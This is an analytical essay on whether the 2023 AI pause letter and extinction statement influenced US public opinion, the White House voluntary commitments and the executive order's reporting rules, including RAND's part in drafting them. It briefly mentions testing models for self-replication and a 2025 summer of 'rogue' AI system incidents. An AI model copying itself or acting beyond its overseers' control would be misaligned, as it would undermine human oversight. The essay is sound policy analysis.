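AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) lists 45 surveys. The polls below are the ones on that list closest to the subjects of the two letters.

| Pollster | Date in 2023 | American sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | 30 January | 805, by phone | Are you worried that AI could threaten human existence? | 55% worried, 44% not |
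| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 | Do you support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? (asked after a message in favour) | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov | 11 April | 1,000 | The same pause, in a follow-up with some modified questions | 58% support, 23% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities | 14 April | 2,444 | Do you support a pause on AI research? (asked after messages for and against) | 51% support, 25% oppose |
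| Reuters/Ipsos | 15 May | 4,415 | Could AI's uncontrollable effects put humankind's future at risk? | 61% agree |
| Rethink Priorities | 3 June | 2,407 | Do you agree with the extinction statement? | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| YouGov | 5 June | 2,000 | Do you agree with the extinction statement? | 55% agree, 18% disagree |
| YouGov | 5 June | 2,000 | Do you support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | 56% support, 20% oppose |
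| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | 21 July | 1,001 voters | Do you agree with the extinction statement? | 70% agree, 11% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | 21 July | 1,001 voters | Do you support a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research? | 49% support, 25% oppose |

Two months before the pause letter, 55 percent of Americans told Monmouth that they worried about AI as a threat to human existence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll two weeks before the extinction statement, 61 percent saw AI as a possible risk to humankind's future. The pollsters asked different questions, so the difference between these figures does not show that concern rose. But the public already tended to agree with the extinction statement when it was published.

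The wording of the question matters a great deal. Support for a pause fell from 69 percent to 51 percent between two polls within 11 days in April, and it is hard to believe that one American in six had changed their mind. The first poll, by YouGov, gave people only the case for a pause. The second was by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with links to effective altruism, which set out to repeat YouGov's poll with the arguments on both sides (Elsey and Moss 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). The AI Policy Institute's later figure of 70 percent is not good evidence that agreement grew over the summer, because the institute campaigns for caution on AI and polled voters, whereas YouGov's June poll covered adults in general.

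Estimates of the chance of extinction are even less stable. In March, the polling firm Public First offered people six possible answers, and the median was a 1 percent chance within a hundred years. In June, Rethink Priorities found a median of 15 percent by 2100. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's real estimate, if they have one, must be far below 15 percent, since they consider several other threats more serious.

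The best evidence that alarm rose comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or both equally. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned and 18 percent more excited. The figures were almost the same in 2022, at 38 and 15 percent, but by August 2023 they were 52 and 10 percent. Pew's samples have more than 10,000 people, so the 14-point rise in concern is far too large to be chance.

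Both the public-alarm explanation and the ChatGPT-alone explanation predict this rise. Pew took no reading between 2022 and August 2023, when GPT-4 was released, both letters were published, Hinton left Google and the Senate held its hearing. The August poll also came after the White House had announced the voluntary commitments, so part of the increase may have been a response to the government's own actions.

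### Looking for the letters in the trends

A few poll questions were close enough in wording and date to compare more directly. In polls dated 9 March and 26 April, Ipsos asked whether the government should act to prevent job losses from AI. Agreement was 64 percent before GPT-4 and the pause letter, and 63 percent after. Disagreement grew from 19 to 26 percent. Because the question was about jobs, the answers might not reflect a new fear of catastrophe, but they show no general rise in demand for government action on AI.

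The best before-and-after comparison for the extinction statement comes from Rethink Priorities, which asked people in April and June how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share who worried at least "a fair amount" was 29 percent in April and 32 percent in June, just after the statement. That 3-point difference is barely larger than the margin of error, which is about 2.6 points for two simple random samples of this size and would be wider after pollsters' weighting. Even if the change is real, Hinton or the Senate hearing could explain it just as well as the statement. YouGov's figures on the six-month pause also barely changed between 11 April and 5 June.

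These results suggest that neither letter caused a large, sudden change in public opinion, but they don't rule out a smaller effect or one that built up over months. The letters also changed what pollsters asked. Before the pause letter, pollsters had no reason to ask about a six-month pause, and after 30 May several used the extinction statement itself as a question. A minister who saw a headline about majority support for a pause was therefore seeing an effect of the letter, even if the letter had not changed any respondent's opinion.

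### Agreement and salience

People who never think about AI can still agree with a statement about it. Political scientists call the importance that people give an issue without being prompted its *salience*. A politician can judge electoral danger better from salience than from agreement, because a voter who puts inflation first will probably forgive inaction on AI.

Gallup measures salience by asking "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and letting people answer in their own words. Gallup (2023) put the question to 1,013 adults between 3 and 25 April, directly after the pause letter. The results have no category for AI, and only about two people gave answers in the nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology". Eighteen percent named the government or poor leadership, 14 percent the economy and 9 percent the cost of living.

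The same table shows that the question can pick up sudden alarm. Mentions of guns rose from 1 percent in March to 7 percent in April, after a shooting at a Nashville school on 27 March. Press coverage of the pause letter began two days after the shooting, but the technology category did not change. Gallup (2024) shows that the category was still tiny a year later, never exceeding 1 percent in the seven monthly polls up to June 2024.

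Gallup's question is a demanding test, since a person can worry about several things and name only one. But easier tests give similar results. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, people seldom chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) found that the most common reason for rejecting the extinction statement, given by 36 percent of those who rejected it, was that other priorities mattered more, often climate change. Elsey and Moss, reporting on the June poll, wrote that reducing AI risk was "still only just surfacing" in public discussion.

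One series of surveys does show extinction risk from AI becoming more prominent in people's minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share giving answers such as "AI", "robots" or "computers" rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023 and 15 percent in April 2024. Each survey had only 300 respondents, so the 5-point rise up to April 2023 is about as large as the margin of error. The 3-point rise over the following year, which included the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, is well within it.

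Later increases in this series were larger, with the share reaching 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The group suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue systems caused the rise. If so, these developments raised awareness more than the letters of 2023 did. The group calls its method rough. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto doubted that a majority yet supported regulation aimed specifically at extinction.

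When most people agree on an issue but few consider it a priority, officials can act without facing much pressure to do so, and they are free to choose the remedy. In the Ipsos poll of 26 April, majorities supported nine of ten proposed government actions on AI, including disclosure rules (77 percent), licences for developers (74 percent) and an oversight body (69 percent). The executive order contained disclosure rules but no licensing system. Public opinion cannot explain that choice, since the two ideas were about equally popular.

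In another example from that summer, Ipsos asked about the voluntary commitments a few days after the White House announced them, and 71 percent of respondents wanted Congress to make them legal requirements. Congress passed no such law that year, and it could easily disappoint this majority because most of them cared more about other issues.

### Experiments with extinction messages

Because polls taken during a busy news year cannot isolate the effect of one message, experiments are a useful supplement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or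 its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 7 and 6 percent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Even people who had read these headlines thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than a catastrophe.

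Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test a common complaint about the letters, that fear of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The next, larger experiment did not reproduce this result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts this as evidence about individuals but points out that such fear could still divert institutions' funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The effect on institutions matters here because governments, which have limited staff, wrote the policies of 2023.

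The experiments make it plausible that coverage of the letters slightly increased fear of catastrophe, but they can't show how large the effect was in 2023. The participants had already lived through that year, so five more headlines may have moved them less than the first ones did, and people who agree to read headlines for a survey pay more attention than people scrolling past them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether participants would support a petition or AI regulation, which would be closer to political pressure, but the main text of their article does not report the results.

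*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the best. A campaign to mobilise voters in 2023 would have done better to talk about jobs or children than about extinction. The extinction statement may still have been well designed for a smaller audience.

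### Alarm among experts and officials

People who think the open letters influenced policy can accept all of this and still argue that the letters worked by showing officials what experts think. On this view, Hinton and Bengio could worry Biden's and Sunak's advisers even though voters did not list AI as a problem.

The experts were worried before the letters. *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, includes a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent, and an average of 14 percent, to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a 2023 survey, the average was between 14 and 19.4 percent, depending on how the question was phrased. The letters therefore can't have created most of the experts' concern, but they could have made it visible by putting famous names under a sentence that officials could read quickly.

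Public polls cannot test this, because they don't sample the few dozen people who were deciding what the White House and Downing Street would do. They can weaken the version of the public-alarm explanation in which officials acted because they feared angry voters, but not the version in which officials read about worried experts in the newspaper and became worried themselves. Only the officials' own records from the spring of 2023 could show whether that happened.

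Officials probably learned more from some signatures than from others. The White House had already met Altman and Amodei that month, so it may have learned little from seeing their names on the extinction statement. It could have learned more from seeing Bengio's or Hinton's, unless they had also been in touch privately.

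## Tracing the White House voluntary commitments

Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work that produced the voluntary commitments. Politico Magazine's November 2023 profile of Reed is the main account of how he did it and what worried him. The White House's notices and speeches from that summer are less candid, but officials wrote them at the time, so they help check what Reed and others said later.

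### From a private briefing to the July announcement

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology briefed Reed on AI in the spring of 2023, according to Politico. Reed had helped set up the center, a nonprofit that criticises the incentives behind technology products, in 2018. He also worked from 2015 to 2020 with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, which announced his return in *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*.

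The briefing probably resembled a talk that the Center for Humane Technology dates to 9 March. The center's *The AI Dilemma* describes the talk as applying the lessons of social media to AI, and reports that people inside the AI industry had approached the center with their concerns. The talk came five days before GPT-4's release and almost three weeks before newspapers covered the pause letter, so the letter did not cause the center's alarm. The talk has had 3.6 million views. Harris was therefore campaigning publicly in the same season that he briefed Reed in private.

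Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, describes how Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office one day in March to show Biden the technology and what was coming. Press coverage of the pause letter began only in the last three days of that month, so it could have prompted her only if she showed him then.

On 4 May ten senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped in. Politico reports that officials asked the companies to return within a month with proposed rules. The White House (2023) record of the meeting mentions the executives' promise to keep engaging with the administration, but no deadline or request for proposals.

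Other evidence makes the request believable. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI that June, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the White House had brought in the chief executives to discuss the need for voluntary commitments and then worked on them with the companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) quoted the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, as saying on 9 June, five weeks after the meeting, that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". It also reported that officials had chosen a voluntary approach partly because they feared regulation would be too slow. Zients's remark fits both a deadline of about a month and Politico's account of joint drafting.

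By 20 June top officials were meeting two or three times a week about AI, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). That day Biden met outside experts in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris, Common Sense Media head Jim Steyer, and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI. Their advice that day cannot explain why the White House wanted pledges, since drafting of the pledges had begun at least 11 days earlier, but it could have changed a clause.

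People at the companies also had opportunities to speak to the White House. Biden spent part of the previous day at a fundraiser hosted by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to a Reuters report cited in the Tampa Free Press' *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed*. After the May meeting, the White House hosted another on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request. Former president Barack Obama had also laid some of the groundwork for companies to agree to testing before release, according to aides who spoke to NBC News and are cited in The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*.

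The White House also consulted 20 foreign governments. By the announcement on 21 July, Amazon, Inflection and Meta had joined the four companies from the May meeting.

### What the companies promised and what they kept

Much of the outline already existed on 4 May. The White House record lists three main topics of discussion, and each has a counterpart in the White House's July text.

| Topic on 4 May | Promise in July | What companies could still decide |
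|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AI systems | Internal and outside red-teaming for major public releases | Whether to release a model that does badly |
| Openness with officials and the public | Reports on significant new models, and sharing of information about risks | Which dangerous abilities they can responsibly disclose |
| Security against malicious actors | Limits on access to unreleased weights, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws | How strict the security is, and whether to publish the weights later |
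| Not one of the three topics | Watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-made audio and images | Whether to mark text |
| Not one of the three topics | Research on societal risks, and AI for problems such as cancer | How much to spend |

The extinction statement came out after this meeting, so it can't explain the first three rows. Tristan Harris's briefing and the pause letter could.

The companies were already doing much of what they promised. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did red-teaming. A *New York Times* report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, cited experts who thought the pledges as a whole reflected existing practice. It called the agreed rules largely "the lowest common denominator" and said companies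 would want to protect their models from thieves anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) described the package slightly more favourably, as formalising some existing measures and expanding others.

The definition of scope further reduced what the companies had to do. Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and anything else then on the market. The pledges therefore required no new tests or reports for the chatbots that had alarmed people that spring.

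The text also doesn't address points on which the companies disagreed. Meta had let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more cautious. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, observe that the pledges give no guidance on when a company should publish its model weights or how red-team results should affect a decision to release a model. Meta and a company that thought Meta's policy was dangerous could therefore both sign without changing their own policies.

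At least one company publicly supported stronger measures. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters that it favoured licences for the most powerful models, checks on who was using them and a national registry of high-risk systems. None of these appears in the July text. Given Smith's support, it is too simple to explain the missing licences by saying that the companies wanted weak rules. The White House could not have created a mandatory licensing system by agreement with seven companies. Smith's support doesn't show that Microsoft was unusually public-spirited, since smaller competitors feared that such rules would lead to regulatory capture, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023).

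### Reed's worries and the letters' subject

Reed told Politico that he worried about voice cloning, scams and a loss of trust in what people see and hear. Ordinary people might suffer these harms from existing tools, whereas the letters were mainly about more powerful ones.

The July promise to mark AI-made audio and images fits Reed's worries well, but it is rather weak protection against fraud. It covers only new systems from the companies that signed, none of which was mainly a voice-cloning business, and a fraudster could use somebody else's software. It also exempts the default voices of AI assistants, on the grounds that listeners can easily recognise them.

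Reed's worries explain less of the promise on testing. The companies promised to pay significant attention to whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, control physical systems or make copies of itself. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients named two "big danger zones". One was national security, including biosecurity and cyberattacks, and the other was scams, privacy and discrimination. The final commitments cover both, so Reed's worries can't have been the White House's only motive.

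The item about models copying themselves is the part of the pledges closest to the subject of the letters. Few people would think of testing for it after using ChatGPT, and neither Reed nor Zients listed it among his main concerns, so somebody with specialist knowledge must have suggested it. That person might have worked for one of the companies, an outside group or the White House, so the item is evidence that experts were involved but not that any particular group had influence.

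Biden's explanation was closer to Reed's. In his six-minute speech on 21 July, he mentioned the harm done by social media, threats to democracy and the disruption of jobs, but not extinction or either letter (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

His silence is only weak evidence that the letters did not matter. Suppose, for illustration, that he had a 0.7 chance of leaving extinction out of a short speech beside seven executives if the letters had moved him, and a 0.9 chance if they had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, which lowers a 50 percent probability that the letters moved him to about 44 percent. Reed's remarks to Politico deserve a little more weight because they were about his own motives. Still, a political adviser has good reason to talk about scams, which voters understand, even if he also worries about stranger risks.

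### Whose alarm?

Officials were alarmed. Reed said Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone" in an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2023) published on the day of the executive order. But most of the known causes of the president's alarm were inside the White House. Axios reported that aides regularly showed him new AI applications. Buchanan recalled that Biden had seen a fake video of himself and could not tell the difference, and described this as a catalyst. Biden could have had the same reaction in a year without open letters if the technology had been equally good and someone had shown it to him.

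Some evidence favours public alarm. The May meeting took place five weeks after the pause letter reached the newspapers, about as long as a White House might need to arrange a meeting with four chief executives. Press attention also made Buchanan's job easier. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that Roose's 2023 article in the *New York Times* had brought AI to a new, non-technical group of people. He was presumably referring to the February story about Bing, which appeared before the pause letter.

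Buchanan also gives a reason to doubt that officials needed much persuading. He and a few colleagues had arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that AI would matter for national security, and they spent 2021 and 2022 getting export restrictions on advanced chips into place. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them when few others cared. Buchanan has an interest in presenting himself as early and right, but the restrictions are on record. They show that some officials already took advanced AI seriously, but not that those officials were planning safety pledges.

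The case for private influence begins with Reed's long connection to the Center for Humane Technology, which gave Tristan Harris access that a stranger would have lacked. Harris met the president in June, according to KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). The administration's reasoning also resembled the center's. Zients told Axios that the White House had learned from social media to "move fast", and Biden also compared AI to social media in his speech.

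This evidence is weaker than it looks. Reed helped to set up the center because he already cared about its subject, so he may have reached similar conclusions without the briefing. Lawmakers had struggled with social media for years, and a politician could have drawn the comparison without Harris. On its page about the talk, the center claims that the talk informed policy discussions "at the highest levels", but the only officials it names are governors and their offices. The center may have left out the president out of discretion, but nonprofits have good reason to advertise such influence, so the omission is slight evidence against the briefing having decided anything.

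Reed's friends also did not obviously get what they wanted. Steyer, who had worked with Reed for years and had met Biden a month before the announcement, would have chosen a different policy. On the day of the announcement, he said history shows that many technology companies do not live up to voluntary pledges.

The exact date of Harris's briefing would help explain the May meeting. If the briefing came before 29 March and Reed started work on the companies directly afterwards, it would be a serious alternative to the pause letter as the cause. If it came later, Reed may have asked for it because of the letter, which would make the briefing a step between the letter and the meeting rather than a separate cause.

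### Company interest and government pressure

The companies' own interest explains the content of the pledges better than either public alarm or Reed's advisers do. It explains why the pledges overlapped with existing practice, exempted products already on sale, set no security standard and did not mention publishing weights. According to the *New York Times* report, the companies also hoped to forestall or shape legislation and to look responsible. They had the structural power that Dür describes, because nobody could make them sign.

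Self-interest explains much less about why the pledges existed at all. The companies could have made a joint promise at any time after ChatGPT came out, but they made one after officials had called them in and worked with them on the text. The White House had its own reasons for choosing a pledge. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that officials might feel "stymied by the split Congress" and want to look as if they were doing something. Zients's worry about slow regulation is a similar but more flattering explanation.

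Defenders of the pledges reply that government pressure made companies promise more than they wanted to. The government did apply pressure. Biden had told the chief executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", and his staff were preparing an executive order. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI in July. Zients told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the White House would use every means it had to hold companies to their word. Even a company that already tested its models gave up the option of quietly stopping when it signed.

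Buchanan's example is the promise to publish reports on new models, which he called "a big request" from civil society. He said that by June 2024 companies were publishing long reports on their tests with every major release. This is evidence for the reply, though he had helped run the policy he was praising. The evidence would be stronger if he had named a company that resisted publishing reports in 2023 or had published none before July of that year.

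The promise to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices shows how hard it is to tell whether companies gave in to pressure or promised what they already planned to do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement, and can hardly have organised it in that time. They may have created it to satisfy the White House, or they may have been planning it anyway and offered it as a concession that required nothing new of them. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promise but were not among the founders.

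A change that the White House made in September is better evidence that officials did more than write down what companies offered. Under the July wording, the commitments would cover a new model from a company lagging behind GPT-4 only if that model surpassed every other in the industry. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so a lagging company's next big model would count. The eight companies that signed that month accepted a condition that the July text would have spared most of them. Nobody has shown who asked for the change, and the leading companies may have been happy for their rivals to take on the same work.

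## Tracing the executive order clause by clause

The executive order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects including weapons, visas, trade unions, discrimination and the government's own software, so it probably had more than one author and more than one motive. For example, whoever supplied the thresholds for large AI models may never have seen the passage on collective bargaining.

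The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation known for its defence work, has the best-documented role of any outside contributor. RAND accepts that its researchers helped, but it disagrees with its critics about how much the researchers wrote and whose ideas the main provisions were. They disagree mostly about section 4.2, which sets reporting rules for developers of the largest models.

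### The wording of section 4.2

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on training plans, model weights and red-team tests. A company had to report even if it had only shown an intent to develop a dual-use foundation model. The reports had to cover who owned and held the weights, how the company protected training from sophisticated attackers, and what it had done to make the model safer. A model counted as dual-use even if it had safeguards to stop customers from using its dangerous abilities.

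Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher limit would probably have missed all of them. The smallest cluster covered by the order's separate rule for computing clusters could perform 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes at full speed.

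The legal basis helps explain why the duty was only to report. The Defense Production Act lets a president collect information from industry for national defence. It is a much less obvious basis for licensing AI developers or stopping a release, either of which would probably have needed a new law. So the White House could have agreed with an adviser who wanted stronger rules and still lacked the power to impose them.

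Part of the wording comes from the voluntary commitments of July. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on red-team tests, but companies had to start reporting about six months before that deadline. Section 4.2 listed the tests whose results they should report in the meantime: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The July commitments contain a very similar list. Self-replication is an unusual thing to test for, and the same White House produced both texts, so officials very likely reused their own list. An outsider may have suggested it to them before July, but testimony given in September cannot be its source.

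Another part of the order builds on one from President Trump's first term. Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The rules would also require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers' identities. For these rules Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. His order takes its definitions of cloud services from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Trump's order supplied the legal framework, but someone in 2023 had to propose applying it to AI training.

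### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped to write the order, and most later accusations go back to that report. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the report in a September 2024 letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Politico found that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) makes the slightly stronger claim that RAND's work extended to drafting the final documents. Both accounts depend on Politico's reporting, so they add little evidence.

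RAND has confirmed that it was involved. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and a spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*, a RAND spokesperson said in 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

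These statements are compatible because Matheny's reported acknowledgement was about RAND, while the denial was about Matheny himself. The head of a large organisation can know that his staff are helping the White House without writing or editing anything himself.

But the denial covers only one way Matheny could have had influence. He ran the organisation and decided how to spend some of its largest gifts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of his Senate testimony on 19 April, Matheny (2023) said that AI's use in new cyber weapons and bioweapons kept him up at night. He thought the most likely danger came from models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. Theft, cyberattacks and biological weapons are also central to section 4.2. An official could have picked up these concerns from Matheny, though many other people shared them.

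The more important disagreement is about who had the ideas. Liberty Nation, an opinionated conservative outlet, quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had acted as "the initial recommender for key provisions". To the researcher, that made RAND an "influence operation" rather than a source of technical assistance. The distinction is good but hard to apply. If an official asked RAND for ways to monitor large models, its answer would be both a response to a request and the first recommendation. The researcher's case is much stronger if RAND first persuaded the official that large models needed monitoring. None of these accounts names an official or dates a request.

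Helping the government is also RAND's ordinary business. Matheny (2023) told senators on 8 March that RAND managed four research centres for the federal government. Officials with a question about AI and weapons would naturally have considered asking RAND. Contact alone is therefore weak evidence of unusual influence, though the advice was not necessarily neutral.

RAND's admission deserves more weight than a campaign group's boast to donors would, because RAND describes itself as nonpartisan and by December 2023 the story was embarrassing enough that a denial would have been convenient. The admission is therefore strong evidence that RAND's researchers contributed to the order. It gives little indication of how much of their work survived, which would require comparing their drafts with the final text.

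### Six recommendations and one number

Cruz instead tried to compare the order with a public document, the testimony that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. He claimed in his letter that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) asked for considerably more than Biden ordered.

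| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in section 4 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large computing clusters, adequate cybersecurity for them, and checks on customers who run very large computations | Reports on clusters, and proposed reports on foreign customers | Required security for clusters, and checks on American customers |
| Required security for models above 10^26 operations | Reports on security measures above the same threshold | Any required level of security |
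| Independent assessment before training, during it and before release, with unsafe models held back | Companies' reports on their own tests, and a government study of possible rules | Independent assessment, and any power to delay a release |
| A safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Compulsory reports to the government | Protection for those who share |
| Identity checks on customers for gene-synthesis services and machines | A framework that includes customer screening | A direct duty on every seller |
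| Required screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | A screening framework, which federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow | A duty that covers all buyers, and the length |

Alstott compared his third recommendation to the government's review of rocket launches, in which a regulator can stop a launch. Section 4.2 gave nobody the power to stop a model. The fourth recommendation has no real counterpart in section 4.2. The order did more to carry out the last two, because it required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy from gene-synthesis suppliers who follow the framework. But the order also told officials to draw on existing government guidance for gene synthesis, so officials had not learned of the subject from Alstott.

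Cruz also opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had shaped it. His letter presents section 4 as a plan to control speech, although the tests listed in that section are about weapons, software flaws and self-replication.

The best match is the number 10^26, but it is only moderately unusual, so others could have chosen it without a shared source. Alstott described a system at that threshold as several times larger than any earlier AI system, so anyone who wanted a round number that exempted existing products might have picked it. The White House had already exempted existing products from many of the July pledges.

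The order's other two numbers don't match Alstott's testimony. He suggested requiring reports on clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the threshold at 10^20 operations a second, which 10,000 chips could reach only if each performed 10^16. That is about ten times the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The order would therefore have missed many clusters that Alstott wanted to cover. The biological threshold of 10^23 does not appear in his testimony. Either RAND's private drafts differed from its public advice, or somebody else set these two numbers.

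The timing of the testimony weakens it further as evidence. Alstott spoke 41 days before Biden signed the order, and the White House had announced on 21 July that it was preparing one. By mid-September officials probably had a draft of section 4.2. Alstott may have been repeating in public what RAND had already told officials in private, or he may have learned what the draft contained and endorsed it. A match on 10^26 is about equally likely in both cases, so it suggests some contact between RAND and the drafters but doesn't show which of them had the number first.

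Alstott did say that his testimony built on Matheny's earlier appearances before Congress, so RAND had not invented all of its advice that month. But other people were discussing similar ideas. In the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Mitt Romney mentions proposals to track and restrict powerful chips before any witness speaks. In March, the pause letter had called for tracking large pools of computing power. Romney might have heard the idea from RAND, the letter or one of the many technology experts who he said had been briefing senators.

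Romney also said in those opening remarks that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, cites his fear as a sign that Alstott's message had "landed". Alstott may have strengthened Romney's view, but he didn't create it that afternoon.

The same article describes a bolder proposal from Alstott, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He emailed it to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, on 19 April, the day of Matheny's testimony about cyber weapons. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said this was because the plan was not yet final. The order contains no licensing system. Failing to get such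 a distinctive request would usually be evidence against strong influence, but it counts for less here because Biden probably could not have created a licensing system by order.

### The dates of the grants

Critics link RAND's work on the order to money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's October article lists grants of $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on potential risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023), a grant notice from the couple's foundation, records another $10.5 million in October. Matheny could decide how to spend all three grants.

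The October grant can't have paid for drafting that RAND did in the summer. Matheny divided the money among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research to inform policymakers. RAND could have expected the grant before it arrived, but nothing in the notice connects it to the order. RAND's influence with officials might even have helped it win the grant, since a funder has good reason to support an organisation that officials already consult.

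Cruz's letter says that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, which is the sum of the April and October grants. About two-thirds of that money came too late to explain the draft. His figure leaves out the May grant, which came early enough and was for biosecurity, the subject of section 4.4 and of the lower threshold in section 4.2.

Even the early grants are only a partial explanation. Matheny had testified about AI in March, and both he and Alstott had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House before joining RAND. Open Philanthropy's money may have given RAND the staff to answer officials quickly, but it did not create the two men's interest in the subject. Hiday said that RAND's guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Even if they do, a funder does not need to change anyone's analysis if it supports people who already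 agree with it.

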